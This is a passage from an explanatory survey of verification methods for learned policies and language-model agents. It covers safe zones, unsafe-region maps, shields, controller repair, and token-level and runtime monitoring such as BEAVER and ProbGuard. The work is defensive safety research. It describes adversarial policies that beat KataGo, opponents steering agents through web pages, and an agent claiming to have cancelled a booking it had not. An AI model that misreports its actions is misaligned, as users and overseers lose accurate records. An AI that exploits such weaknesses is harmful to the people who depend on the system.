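The last Othello figure is incomplete because the computer ran out of storage after listing positions with up to 25 of the 36 discs. The first two Connect Four figures assume that the search always tries the best move first, which was possible only because researchers had already solved the game completely. These figures therefore measure the size of the proof, and finding the proof without that help would take more work. In both games, extending coverage to every position the program can meet takes much less work than extending it to every position in the game. For the standard eight-by-eight board, *Othello is Solved* (2023) presents a weak solution and describes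 a strong one as intractable.

A policy that is safe from the start state is also safe from every state it reaches, so a yes-or-no safety guarantee for the start state covers those later states too. A guarantee about how well a policy performs may not. For example, a treatment policy could meet a target for average survival and still make poor choices for patients who recover unexpectedly well.

### Small sets that contain whole runs

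When there are too many reachable states to cover, a developer might cover only the likely ones. The obvious method, picking the states that the policy visits most often, can leave out necessary ones. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a company that reduces an office program to its most popular states. The state that lets users save their work might not be among them.

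Cohen and colleagues look instead for small sets that contain most runs from beginning to end. They consider runs of a fixed number of steps, H, from one start state. A run escapes a set F if it visits at least one state outside F. The escape probability is

Δ(F) = Pr(a run visits at least one state outside F).

The escape probability is 0 for the set of all states and 1 for the empty set. Given a limit ρ, the aim is to find the smallest set with an escape probability of at most ρ. Cohen and colleagues call any set that meets the limit a safe zone, but it can contain fail states, because "safe" here means only that runs rarely leave the set.

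Suppose every run starts at s₀ and moves to a₁ with probability 0.3, to a₂ with probability 0.3, or to c with probability 0.4. Runs that reach a₁ or a₂ stay there. Runs that reach c move on to one of ten other states, called leaves, with equal probability. Suppose also that the developer can cover only three states. The three most visited are s₀, c and either a₁ or a₂, which tie for third.

| Set | Runs that stay inside | Escape probability |
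|---|---|---|
| s₀, c and a₁ | Those that go to a₁ | 0.7 |
| s₀, a₁ and a₂ | Those that go to a₁ or a₂ | 0.4 |

Covering c helps only if the set also includes at least one leaf, because every run through c goes on to a leaf. Once c is covered, each leaf adds only 4% of runs.

Choosing the most visited states minimises the average number of uncovered states per run. This would be the right aim if every uncovered state did the same small amount of harm, but a single one can be enough to cause a failure.

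### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Finding the smallest safe zone is NP-hard, even when all transition probabilities are known and runs have only two steps. Cohen and colleagues prove this using cliques. A graph is a set of points with connections between some of them, and a clique is a group of those points that are all connected to each other.

Suppose every point in a graph has d neighbours, and a run makes two moves, each to a random neighbour. In a clique of k points, each point has k − 1 of its d neighbours inside the clique, so a run that starts there stays inside with probability ((k − 1)/d)². The probability is lower for any set of k points that isn't a clique. A program that could solve the safe-zone problem for every start point could therefore determine whether the graph contains a clique of k points, which is an NP-hard problem.

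Cohen and colleagues' algorithm finds a set that is close to the smallest. It only needs to observe runs of the policy:

1. Begin with a set that contains only the start state.
2. Sample a run and count how many of its states are not yet in the set. Call this number n.
3. If n is at least 1, add all of the run's states with probability 1/n. Otherwise, leave the set as it is.
4. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from a new sample of runs. Stop when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is a small margin of error.

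In the example, a run through c adds two new states at first, so the algorithm accepts only half of these runs. The first run it adds goes through c with probability 0.25, although 40% of all runs go through c.

The 1/n rule also limits the size of the set. A run with n new states has a 1/n chance of adding them, so it adds one state on average, however long it is. Suppose the smallest set that meets the limit ρ has k* states, and that these states are called good and all others bad. Only runs that leave the smallest set can add bad states, and these runs have a total probability of at most ρ. While the growing set has an escape probability above 2ρ, more than ρ of this comes from runs that stay inside the smallest set, which add only good states. The algorithm therefore adds at least as many good states as bad ones on average. There are only k* good states, so the expected size of the final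 set is at most 2k*.

To make the result more reliable, Cohen and colleagues repeat the algorithm several times and keep the smallest set it returns. With probability at least 0.99, this set has at most (2 + δ)k* states and an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε. The developer can make δ and ε arbitrarily small by sampling more runs. The number of runs depends on δ, ε, ρ, H and k*, but not on the total number of states. A method that keeps every state seen in a sample of runs can return a set larger than the smallest possible set by a factor that grows with H.

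Allowing for the doubled escape probability can make the returned set much larger than necessary. Suppose the developer in the example needs an escape probability of at most 0.4. Three states are enough, but the algorithm has to run with ρ slightly below 0.2 to guarantee this. The smallest set that meets this stricter limit has ten states, and the algorithm may return about twice as many.

### Results on a grid

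Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise drifts down. The first policy moves the agent right until it reaches the last column, then up to the goal.

A set of 250 of the 900 states contained more than 80% of this policy's runs. When sets were limited to 60 states, a method based on visit frequencies chose a disconnected set that contained no complete run, while the new algorithm's set contained some.

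A second policy moves to the middle of the grid first and then goes right. 14% of the states contained more than 85% of its runs, and the simpler methods did about as well as the new one. This policy takes more steps on average to reach the goal, but a developer who cares about how much work verification takes might prefer it, because a guarantee for most of its runs has to cover far fewer states.

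### From escaping to failing

An escape probability measures how often runs leave a set, but a developer wants to know how often they fail. A failing run either stays in F or leaves it, so

Pr(failure) = Pr(failure and the run stays in F) + Pr(failure and the run leaves F).

The last term can't be larger than the probability of leaving F, which gives

Pr(failure) ≤ Pr(failure and the run stays in F) + Δ(F).

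If a proof shows that no run can fail while it stays in F, the failure probability is at most the escape probability.

This bound counts every run that leaves F as a failure, so it can be much too high. If the robot starts at (0,9), makes one round trip, and slips with probability 0.1 on each move, it can reach 37 states and actually fails with probability about 0.06.

| Set F | States | Escape probability | Failure inside F | Bound |
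|---|---|---|---|---|
| States on the trip without slips | 9 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Reachable states where p is at most b | 27 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| All reachable states | 37 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The robot leaves the nine-state set as soon as it slips, but it can usually still get home, so the bound is almost ten times too high. It leaves the 27-state set only when it no longer has enough charge to return, so every escape leads to failure and the bound is exact. A good set therefore includes the states from which the policy can recover.

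Over ten round trips, the probability of leaving the 27-state set, and with it the bound, rises to about 0.47.

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the escape probability exactly. It replaces everything outside F with a single state that no run can leave, then computes the probability of being in that state after H steps. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate it from sampled runs. With the formula that Cohen and colleagues use, an estimate that is within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence takes

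ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 runs.

A tester with that many runs could count the failures directly, without the set. The set is still useful because a monitor can detect when a run leaves it, perhaps early enough for a fallback to take over. Also, a proof that no run can fail inside the set doesn't depend on how likely each run is, so it remains valid when the probabilities change.

### When conditions change

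The escape probability does depend on how likely each run is. In the example with s₀, suppose people start using the system differently, so that runs go to c with probability 0.8 and to a₁ and a₂ with probability 0.1 each. The escape probability of the set {s₀, a₁, a₂} then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

There are two simple ways to limit the effect of such a change:

- If the change alters the probability of any group of runs by at most t, the escape probability rises by at most t.
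- If the change makes no run more than r times as likely, the escape probability is at most r times what it was.

In the example, t is 0.4 and r is 2, and both limits give exactly 0.8. In practice, it is hard to know t or r before the system is in use.

An opponent who can choose outcomes is a more serious problem. If they control the move from s₀, they can send every run to c, however rarely runs went there before. The escape probability is then 1, so the bound allows the policy to fail every time. Any system that strangers can influence may face this problem, including a language-model agent that reads web pages.

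For such a system, the covered set must be one that the policy never leaves, whatever the opponent does. Such a set is again an inductive invariant, with the opponent's choices treated as non-deterministic outcomes. If the opponent controls only some outcomes and chance decides the rest, the developer can instead bound the highest escape probability the opponent can cause.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents that learned games by playing against themselves, removing some of their legal actions either at random or according to a strategy trained to do damage. In variants of a small poker game, the trained strategy's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Random testing may therefore understate the danger from an opponent by a wider margin in larger systems, although these games are tiny.

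### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A Go program can be very strong in the states it is likely to meet and still lose consistently in other possible states. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than most humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

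Amateurs can beat the attacker at ordinary Go. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's, and KataGo doesn't detect in time that the ring is in danger of capture. Such positions were presumably rare in KataGo's training games. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

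In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using, was to train KataGo on positions from the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses in a KataGo network and the network then trained against them. The third was a new Go program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program, and the table shows how often those attackers won. Programs play better when they search more, and 64 search steps per move are already enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

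| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the original attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computing power. But finding new attacks also took fairly little. The attack that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power needed to train the program it beat. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, but the one in the first row used an entirely different trick.

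The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The attackers could also query the program's network as often as they liked, which a real opponent might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

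The attacks on KataGo showed that excellent results in likely positions are poor evidence of how well a program plays in positions that an opponent can bring about. Training on known attacks extends good play to more positions, but an opponent needs only one weakness that the training missed. The checkers program doesn't have this problem, because its proof covers every move an opponent can make from the starting position. Nobody has a comparable proof for full-size Go, so the attacks on KataGo didn't break a guarantee.

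### Dividing a limited budget

Even without an opponent, a developer may not have enough time to verify every important state. Suppose the states fall into three regions, A, B and C, and some take longer to verify than others, for example because their states are closer to a change of action. A failure in region C does 1,000 times as much harm as one in A or B. The last column multiplies use by harm.

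| Region | Share of use | Time to verify | Harm per failure | Use × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 hour | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 9% | 4 hours | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 1% | 20 hours | 1,000 | 10 |

With 20 hours, the developer can verify either both A and B or only C. Verifying A and B covers the most use, 99%, and takes only five hours. Verifying C covers the most expected harm, 10 of the total 10.99, or 91%.

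The developer has to compare whole combinations of regions, because ranking them by harm covered per hour would give the wrong answer. That ranking puts A, at 0.9 per hour, ahead of C, at 0.5, but covering A leaves only 19 hours, which is not enough for C. Asking for one more hour is also worthwhile, because 21 hours would be enough for both A and C, which together account for 99% of the expected harm.

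One reason to cover the most use is that the developer can measure use from records and other people can check the figures. The guarantee then applies to nearly everything users do. If failures are about equally harmful everywhere, this choice also prevents the most harm. It is less risky too, because verification times are hard to predict and the developer would have no guarantee at all if the proof for C needed 21 hours.

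The case for covering the most harm is that counting failures gives a minor fault the same weight as a disaster. Ordinary testing also provides the least evidence about rare regions. Of 3,000 random runs, about 30 would be in C and about 2,700 in A, so a proof adds more in C. And if an opponent can choose the region, how often the system normally enters it is irrelevant.

In this example, the case for C is strong even if the figures are quite wrong. C remains the better choice as long as a failure there is more than 99 times as harmful as one in A or B. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, trying to verify C is better on average even with only a one-in-ten chance of finishing in time.

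These calculations assume that unverified regions are equally likely to fail each time they are used. If C were ten times less likely to fail than the others, the two choices would be almost equal. The calculations also assume that each run stays in one region. If most runs passed briefly through C, verifying A and B would cover few complete runs, just as covering c without its leaves covered none.

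The harm estimates have to come from people who understand the consequences and can take responsibility for the decision. The verifier can't supply them, because a model of the system doesn't include how much each outcome matters. For a treatment policy, these people would include doctors and patients, and for a collision-avoidance system, the aviation authorities. The developer shouldn't set the estimates alone, because a low estimate for C would reduce the work from 20 hours to five. The people who supply the estimates only need to agree on whether a failure in C is more than about 100 times as harmful as a failure elsewhere.

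## How can the safe and unsafe regions of a policy be mapped and used?

A developer who wants to protect or repair a policy has to know where it goes wrong. An ordinary verifier gives a single result for a whole set of inputs. If the policy breaks a requirement, the verifier returns one input that causes the failure and stops, whether there are only a few such inputs or millions.

Suppose the battery robot must turn back whenever it is away from the charger with 7 or fewer units of charge. The policy breaks this rule, and a verifier might return (3,6) as proof. A map would show every state where the policy breaks the rule, which are positions 1 to 9 with a charge of 6 or 7. These are 18 of the 72 states the rule covers, so the violation rate is 25%.

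Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, find such a rate by asking a verifier two questions about a region:

1. Does the policy ever break the rule here? If not, the region contains no violations.
2. Does the policy ever keep the rule here? If not, the whole region is in violation.

If both answers are "yes", the program cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. For the robot, charges 0 to 3 contain no violations. Charges 4 to 7 are mixed, so the program splits them into 4 to 5, which contain no violations, and 6 to 7, which contain only violations. This resembles branch and bound, except that the search can't stop at the first violation.

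### Why an exact map is so expensive

Finding one forbidden input is NP-complete, and counting all of them is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. The proof reuses the network that encodes 3-SAT, whose output equals the number of clauses exactly when an assignment satisfies all of them. If that output is forbidden, the forbidden inputs match the satisfying assignments one to one, so counting the forbidden inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. Even if every NP problem could be solved quickly, it isn't known whether this counting could be. An exact map would give the count, so producing one is at least as hard as counting.

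In the experiments, the exact method took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours.

The researchers therefore also developed a way to estimate the rate:

1. Cut the region so that about half of a sample of violations lies on each side, and keep one side at random.
2. Repeat until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count.
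3. Multiply that count by 2 for every cut.

Each violation survives s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimate is right on average, even if the cuts are uneven. To get a lower bound, the program divides the estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number, repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result. Each result is too high with probability at most 2^(−β), so all t are too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that probability is below 1%. Counting the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper bound in the same way.

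For one ACAS Xu network and one requirement, a standard verifier found a violation in about eight seconds. Estimating the violation rate took four hours and gave a range of 2.35% to 5.22%, while counting the violations exactly produced no result in 24 hours.

### Finding most of the region

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes an inner and an outer bound on the region where a policy picks a forbidden action. Suppose a policy has a single input x, from 0 to 10, and the forbidden action's lead over the other actions lies somewhere between x − 6 and x − 4. If x is above 6, the lead is positive, so the policy certainly picks the forbidden action. If x is below 4, it certainly doesn't. Between 4 and 6, the bounds don't determine whether it does. PREMAP splits the input region to narrow this gap, and its bounds are valid whenever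 it stops.

A developer who wants to avoid every failure needs the outer bound, because the inner bound can miss some. The inner bound is better for collecting examples for retraining, since everything in it is a real violation.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made PREMAP at least ten times faster on control tasks. The faster version can also weight inputs by how likely they are, so a developer can measure how much of a policy's expected use falls in a given region.

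*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, a method that relies on sampling. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate the inputs that lead to forbidden choices from the rest. Each leaf of a tree is a box of inputs. If all the samples in a box lead to forbidden choices but there are too few of them, the program draws about 1,380 more and discards the box if any of these does not. By the same formula as for failure-free runs, a box where less than 99.5% of inputs lead to forbidden choices passes this test at most 0.1% of the time. That confidence applies to each box separately, so if the program tested a thousand boxes below 99.5%, one might well pass.

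The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares these methods on several tasks. The table shows two of these tasks and the number of pieces in each map from the original experiments. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Dubins rejoin is an aerospace control task. ε-ProVe is an earlier sampling method.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
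| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

"Coverage" here means the share of the unsafe region that the method found, not the share of states with a safety guarantee. At 90.8% coverage, the map omits 9.2% of the inputs on which the network makes the forbidden choice, and anyone who treated everything outside the map as safe would wrongly count those inputs as safe. The approximate methods had a 90% coverage target on both tasks, so the VCAS figures don't show how much more each method could have found. On Dubins rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target.

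The error is the fraction of the map that is wrongly included. Wrong inclusions cause false alarms if the map shows forbidden choices, and missed failures if it shows safe inputs.

### What carries over to discrete states

These benchmarks have continuous inputs, such as angles and speeds, and a small number of discrete actions. The hardness proof and the proved bounds also apply to discrete states. If a network makes the right choice at every real-valued point in a box, it also does so at every discrete state in the box.

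The percentages don't apply to discrete systems, because they measure volume, which includes values that no real state has, such as a charge of 5.7. For a discrete system, the developer has to count or sample states.

Boxes also work best when neighbouring values lead to similar decisions. If a variable is only a label, such as which block lies under another, its values have no natural order, and the map may need many more boxes.

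### Running a safeguard only where it is needed

A shield is a program that checks each action against a list of requirements and replaces any action that breaks one. It can greatly slow down an agent, because it normally runs at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, run it only where they haven't proved that the policy's own choices meet the requirements:

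1. ε-ProVe, which comes from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), divides the inputs into regions that appear safe and regions that don't.
2. Marabou checks each region that appears safe. If it finds a violation, the region moves to the other group.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, which averaged about 60,000 in one task, into fewer and larger ones that the agent can search quickly. The merged regions may include safe inputs, which costs time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
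4. While the agent operates, it runs the shield only when its input is in one of these regions.

In Particle World, an agent moves among obstacles using four distance sensors. The researchers trained more than 250 policies and picked five of the best. None of these collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found that each one breaks the requirements on some input. In a separate measurement, their collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and were zero with a shield running at every step.

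The second task, Mapless Navigation, uses a simulated robot with a laser scanner. The table gives the range over five policies for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the shield always on, compared with no shield | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Running time with the shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps on which the shield ran | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
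| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

The saving is large, but the Particle World agents were still at least 13 times slower than without a shield. When the shield was always on, it replaced only 5% to 11% of actions, so a more precise map might save more. Marabou's checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, but they only have to run once, before deployment.

Corsi and colleagues measured collisions only for the shield that is always on. In Particle World, the selective shield has the same guarantee, because it is off only where Marabou has proved the policy's choices acceptable. In Mapless Navigation, they skipped Marabou's checks to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic and an error in the map can hide a failure.

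### Why a map of single decisions isn't enough

In Particle World, the agent must never move towards an obstacle by more than the distance to it. This requirement prevents collisions because the agent moves only in the four directions its sensors face. In Mapless Navigation, an obstacle can lie between two laser beams, so a robot could meet every requirement and still collide, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge.

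The battery robot's policy passes both single-decision checks in the first section but can still fail over a whole run. A map of violations of those checks would be empty, so a shield based on it would never activate.

One solution is to derive the requirement from the fallback, the behavior that takes over when the policy's choice is unacceptable. Let W be a set of states from which the fallback is safe and which it never leaves. The requirement is that every possible outcome of an action stays in W. An agent that starts in W then remains there, whether the policy or the fallback is in control, so a map of single decisions is enough to protect whole runs.

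The robot's fallback can be to drive straight back to the charger and stay there. W then consists of the 55 safe states, where p is at most b. Away from the charger, the requirement forbids moving right when the margin b − p is 0 or 1, because the margin would become negative. The policy breaks this requirement in eight states of W, which are the faults found earlier.

On the run from (6,9), the fallback takes over at (7,8), with 8 units of charge for a trip of 7 moves. If it took over one step later, at (8,7), the robot would run out of charge at position 1. A fallback can therefore fail because it takes over too late, even if every move it makes is correct.

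Finding W requires a model of the whole system, which isn't needed just to map single decisions. W can also be too small to be useful. If any of the robot's moves might slip, W contains only the states at the charger, and the shield would block the robot from ever leaving.

### A proved controller for each start

Another option is to map the start states by whether whole runs from them are safe, then use different policies for different regions. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do this for a fixed number of steps:

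1. Train a controller to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on, keeping a store of regions that came close to failure.
2. Divide the start states into regions and verify the controller from each one over the full number of steps.
3. Group the regions without a proof by the kind of failure, such as hitting a particular obstacle, and retrain a copy of the controller for each group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining regions until each has a proved controller.

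When a run begins, the agent looks up its start state and uses the matching controller for the whole run. The battery robot could do the same with two policies. It would use its usual policy if it started in one of the 35 states where that policy is safe, and drive straight home and stay there if it started in one of the other 20 safe states.

The table shows how many steps Wu and colleagues could prove safe from every start state, compared with the best of five existing training methods.

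| Task | Their method | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car in its lane | 80 | 8 |
| Steering a car around moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| Flying a drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Flying a drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Flying a drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 |

Lane keeping needed one controller, the car among moving obstacles needed two, and the two-dimensional drone needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. In lane keeping, the longer proof came with a much lower driving performance score, 214 compared with up to 383 for the other methods. The loss was smaller or absent in the other tasks.

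A full run lasts 500 steps, so the proofs cover at most 16% of it. The researchers also sampled 10 million start states and saw no failures within 500 steps. By the earlier formula, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million, but it doesn't extend the proofs. The proofs also use a neural network to approximate the physics of each task, so they apply to a real vehicle only if the approximation is good enough.

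### Repairing some regions without breaking others

Retraining a policy to fix one region can break another. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use a map of start states to prevent this. They divide the start states into small regions, run a verifier on each region, and simulate 100 runs from it. They then sort the regions into those with a proof, those with a failing run, and those with neither.

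The program then works through the failing regions, starting with those closest to success. It makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps a change only if every sampled run from the protected regions still succeeds. The protected regions are initially those with a proof, and the program adds each region it repairs. Verification takes too long to repeat after every change (almost four minutes per region in one task), so the program runs the verifier again only at the end.

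This was tested on an underwater vehicle that must stay within a certain distance of a pipe for 30 seconds, and on a car that must get up a hill.

| Regions | Underwater vehicle, before | After | Car, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved to succeed | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| No proof, no failure found | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

The program repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions for the vehicle (81.4%) and 123 of the 523 for the car (23.5%), and no region lost its proof. Without protection, the same kind of search also repaired 730 regions for the vehicle and repaired 189 for the car, but 9 regions for the vehicle and 29 for the car lost their proofs.

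"Repaired" only means that none of the 100 sampled runs fails any more. These runs are not an independent test, because the program had also used them to choose the new weights. For the vehicle, the number of regions with a proof rose by only 32.

The protection also didn't cover regions that had neither a proof nor a known failure. After the repair, 410 of the car's regions failed, and 400 of them were among the 523 that had failed before. No region lost its proof, so the other ten must have come from the 11 regions in this middle group.

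A developer could avoid this by using the original controller for every start region where it hadn't failed and the repaired one elsewhere. Lu and colleagues decided against a separate controller for every region because so many networks would need too much memory. But this approach would need only two controllers, and the experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that a few controllers can cover a large set of start states.

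## What can be guaranteed about a language-model agent?

A language-model agent reads a request, calls a software tool such as a database search or an email program, reads the result and chooses its next action. The language models that crossed Frozen Lake earlier received only a few variables as input and had no memory, so a computer could query them in every state they reached. An agent's next action can depend on everything it has read, so querying it in every state it could reach is impossible.

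### What a state includes

A complete description of the system has to include:

- the text in front of the model, meaning its instructions, the conversation and earlier tool results
- any notes it keeps from one conversation to the next
- the files, accounts and services it can act on

*PROBE* (2026), which audits whether agents follow written policies, uses a similar list. Its checks use the dialogue, the tool calls, their outputs and the state of the environment. The dialogue alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent can tell a customer that it has cancelled a booking without having done so.

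Nobody can list all these states. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, while the largest planning problems described earlier had about 10¹⁴⁸ states. The possible states of files and accounts multiply the number again, and other people can change either while the agent is working.

Solvers for ReLU networks avoid listing states, but they rely on the network becoming linear once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. A transformer doesn't become linear this way because it also uses attention, which replaces the information at each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network calculates the weights from the same text using softmax, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into the weights exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Attention therefore involves exponentials and products of quantities that both depend on the input. Some verifiers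 can bound these functions when the input changes only slightly, but an agent's possible inputs differ by much more than that.

Text generation adds another obstacle. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that existing network verifiers analyze a fixed relation between input and output. A language model, however, samples each token from a probability distribution, adds it to the text and runs again, hundreds of times for a single answer.

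Researchers therefore prove narrower claims. The table shows four kinds.

| What the method checks | States covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest responses to one prompt | One text, for a limited number of tokens | The model in use has the same probabilities as the one checked |
| A Markov chain learned from recorded runs | Situations like the recorded ones | A few chosen facts are enough to predict what happens next |
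| A workflow graph | Every path in the graph | The agent can't act outside the graph |
| Each action, just before it takes effect | Every state | All actions go through the check, and the rules and facts are correct |

Suppose a help-desk agent holds customers' files and has tools to authenticate a customer, read a file and send a file. It may send a file only after authenticating the file's owner.

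### One prompt, token by token

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain in which each state is a piece of text and each step adds a token. The full chain would be far too large to check, so the paper's tool, LLMchecker, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It selects them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has k tokens.

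Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.04. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, the tool keeps the first three, which add up to 0.95. With k = 2, it keeps only the first two, even though their total of 0.8 is below α. The tool assigns the probability of all the dropped tokens to a state where the run ends. Storm then calculates the probability that the property holds.

The experiments used six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and short openings such as "The player won because". Most experiments covered the next five tokens. The largest chain, built from Mistral-7B with α = 0.8 and k = 15, had 260,351 states and took about 13.5 hours to build and check. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B continued with text close to the original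 with probability 0.33, and the smaller Gemma-2B with probability 0.06.

These figures are exact for the reduced chain but only lower bounds for the language model, because male terms may also appear in the outputs that the reduced chain leaves out. If every step keeps just 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the cap of k tokens can lower this further.

A higher threshold helps less than one might expect. If every step keeps 99% of the probability, the share left after 100 tokens is

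0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A check that keeps 99% of the probability at each step leaves about 63% of it unchecked after 100 tokens, which is a short answer for an agent. Keeping 99% over all 100 tokens requires keeping about 99.99% at each step, which creates many more branches.

Sometimes the cap barely changes the computed probability. For Gemma-2B over two tokens with α = 0.9, lowering k from 32,000 to 9 cut the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the probability of male terms only from 0.005 to 0.004. But small losses at each step build up in longer texts.

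### Counting what the search leaves out

BEAVER computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a language model's response obeys a given rule. It always extends the most likely unfinished text first and keeps three totals: the probability of finished responses that obey the rule, of finished responses that break it, and of responses it hasn't yet resolved. The first total is the lower bound, and the sum of the first and third is the upper bound. Both bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

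In the help-desk example, suppose a customer who hasn't authenticated asks for a file. The search settles responses with a total probability of 0.90, and the ones that call the send tool account for 0.02. LLMchecker's method would report 0.02. The unsettled responses, with a total probability of 0.10, could also call the send tool, so the true probability of a call is between 0.02 and 0.12.

That result covers one response to one exact conversation. The agent might still send the file a turn later, and if the customer words the request differently, the calculation has to start again.

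Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Responses had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and checking a prompt for insecure code or toxic text took about two minutes. They called a prompt risky if the bounds proved that the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time. On the toxicity task, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method using the same amount of compute.

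They also drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial ones. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for leaking addresses. This extends coverage from single prompts to a distribution of prompts, although an attacker doesn't have to draw from that distribution.

Another of their experiments tested two reasoning models that wrote out their reasoning, including a draft of some code, before answering. When the draft was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Checking an agent's reasoning therefore doesn't replace checking its actions.

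The method requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that is only available as a service. It also takes more computation as the response gets longer. It could work for a short tool call, but it is not yet practical for an agent that reasons at length before making the call.

### A model learned from recorded runs

A developer can also ignore the text and describe the agent by a few facts about its situation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates are enough for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up.

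The tool turns recorded runs into sequences of these abstract states and builds a Markov chain by counting the steps between them. In one model, 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen led to the stove being on, so that transition gets a probability of about 0.17. While the agent works, the tool uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the tool stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

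The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. The table gives the results with a threshold of 0.9.

| Monitor's response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

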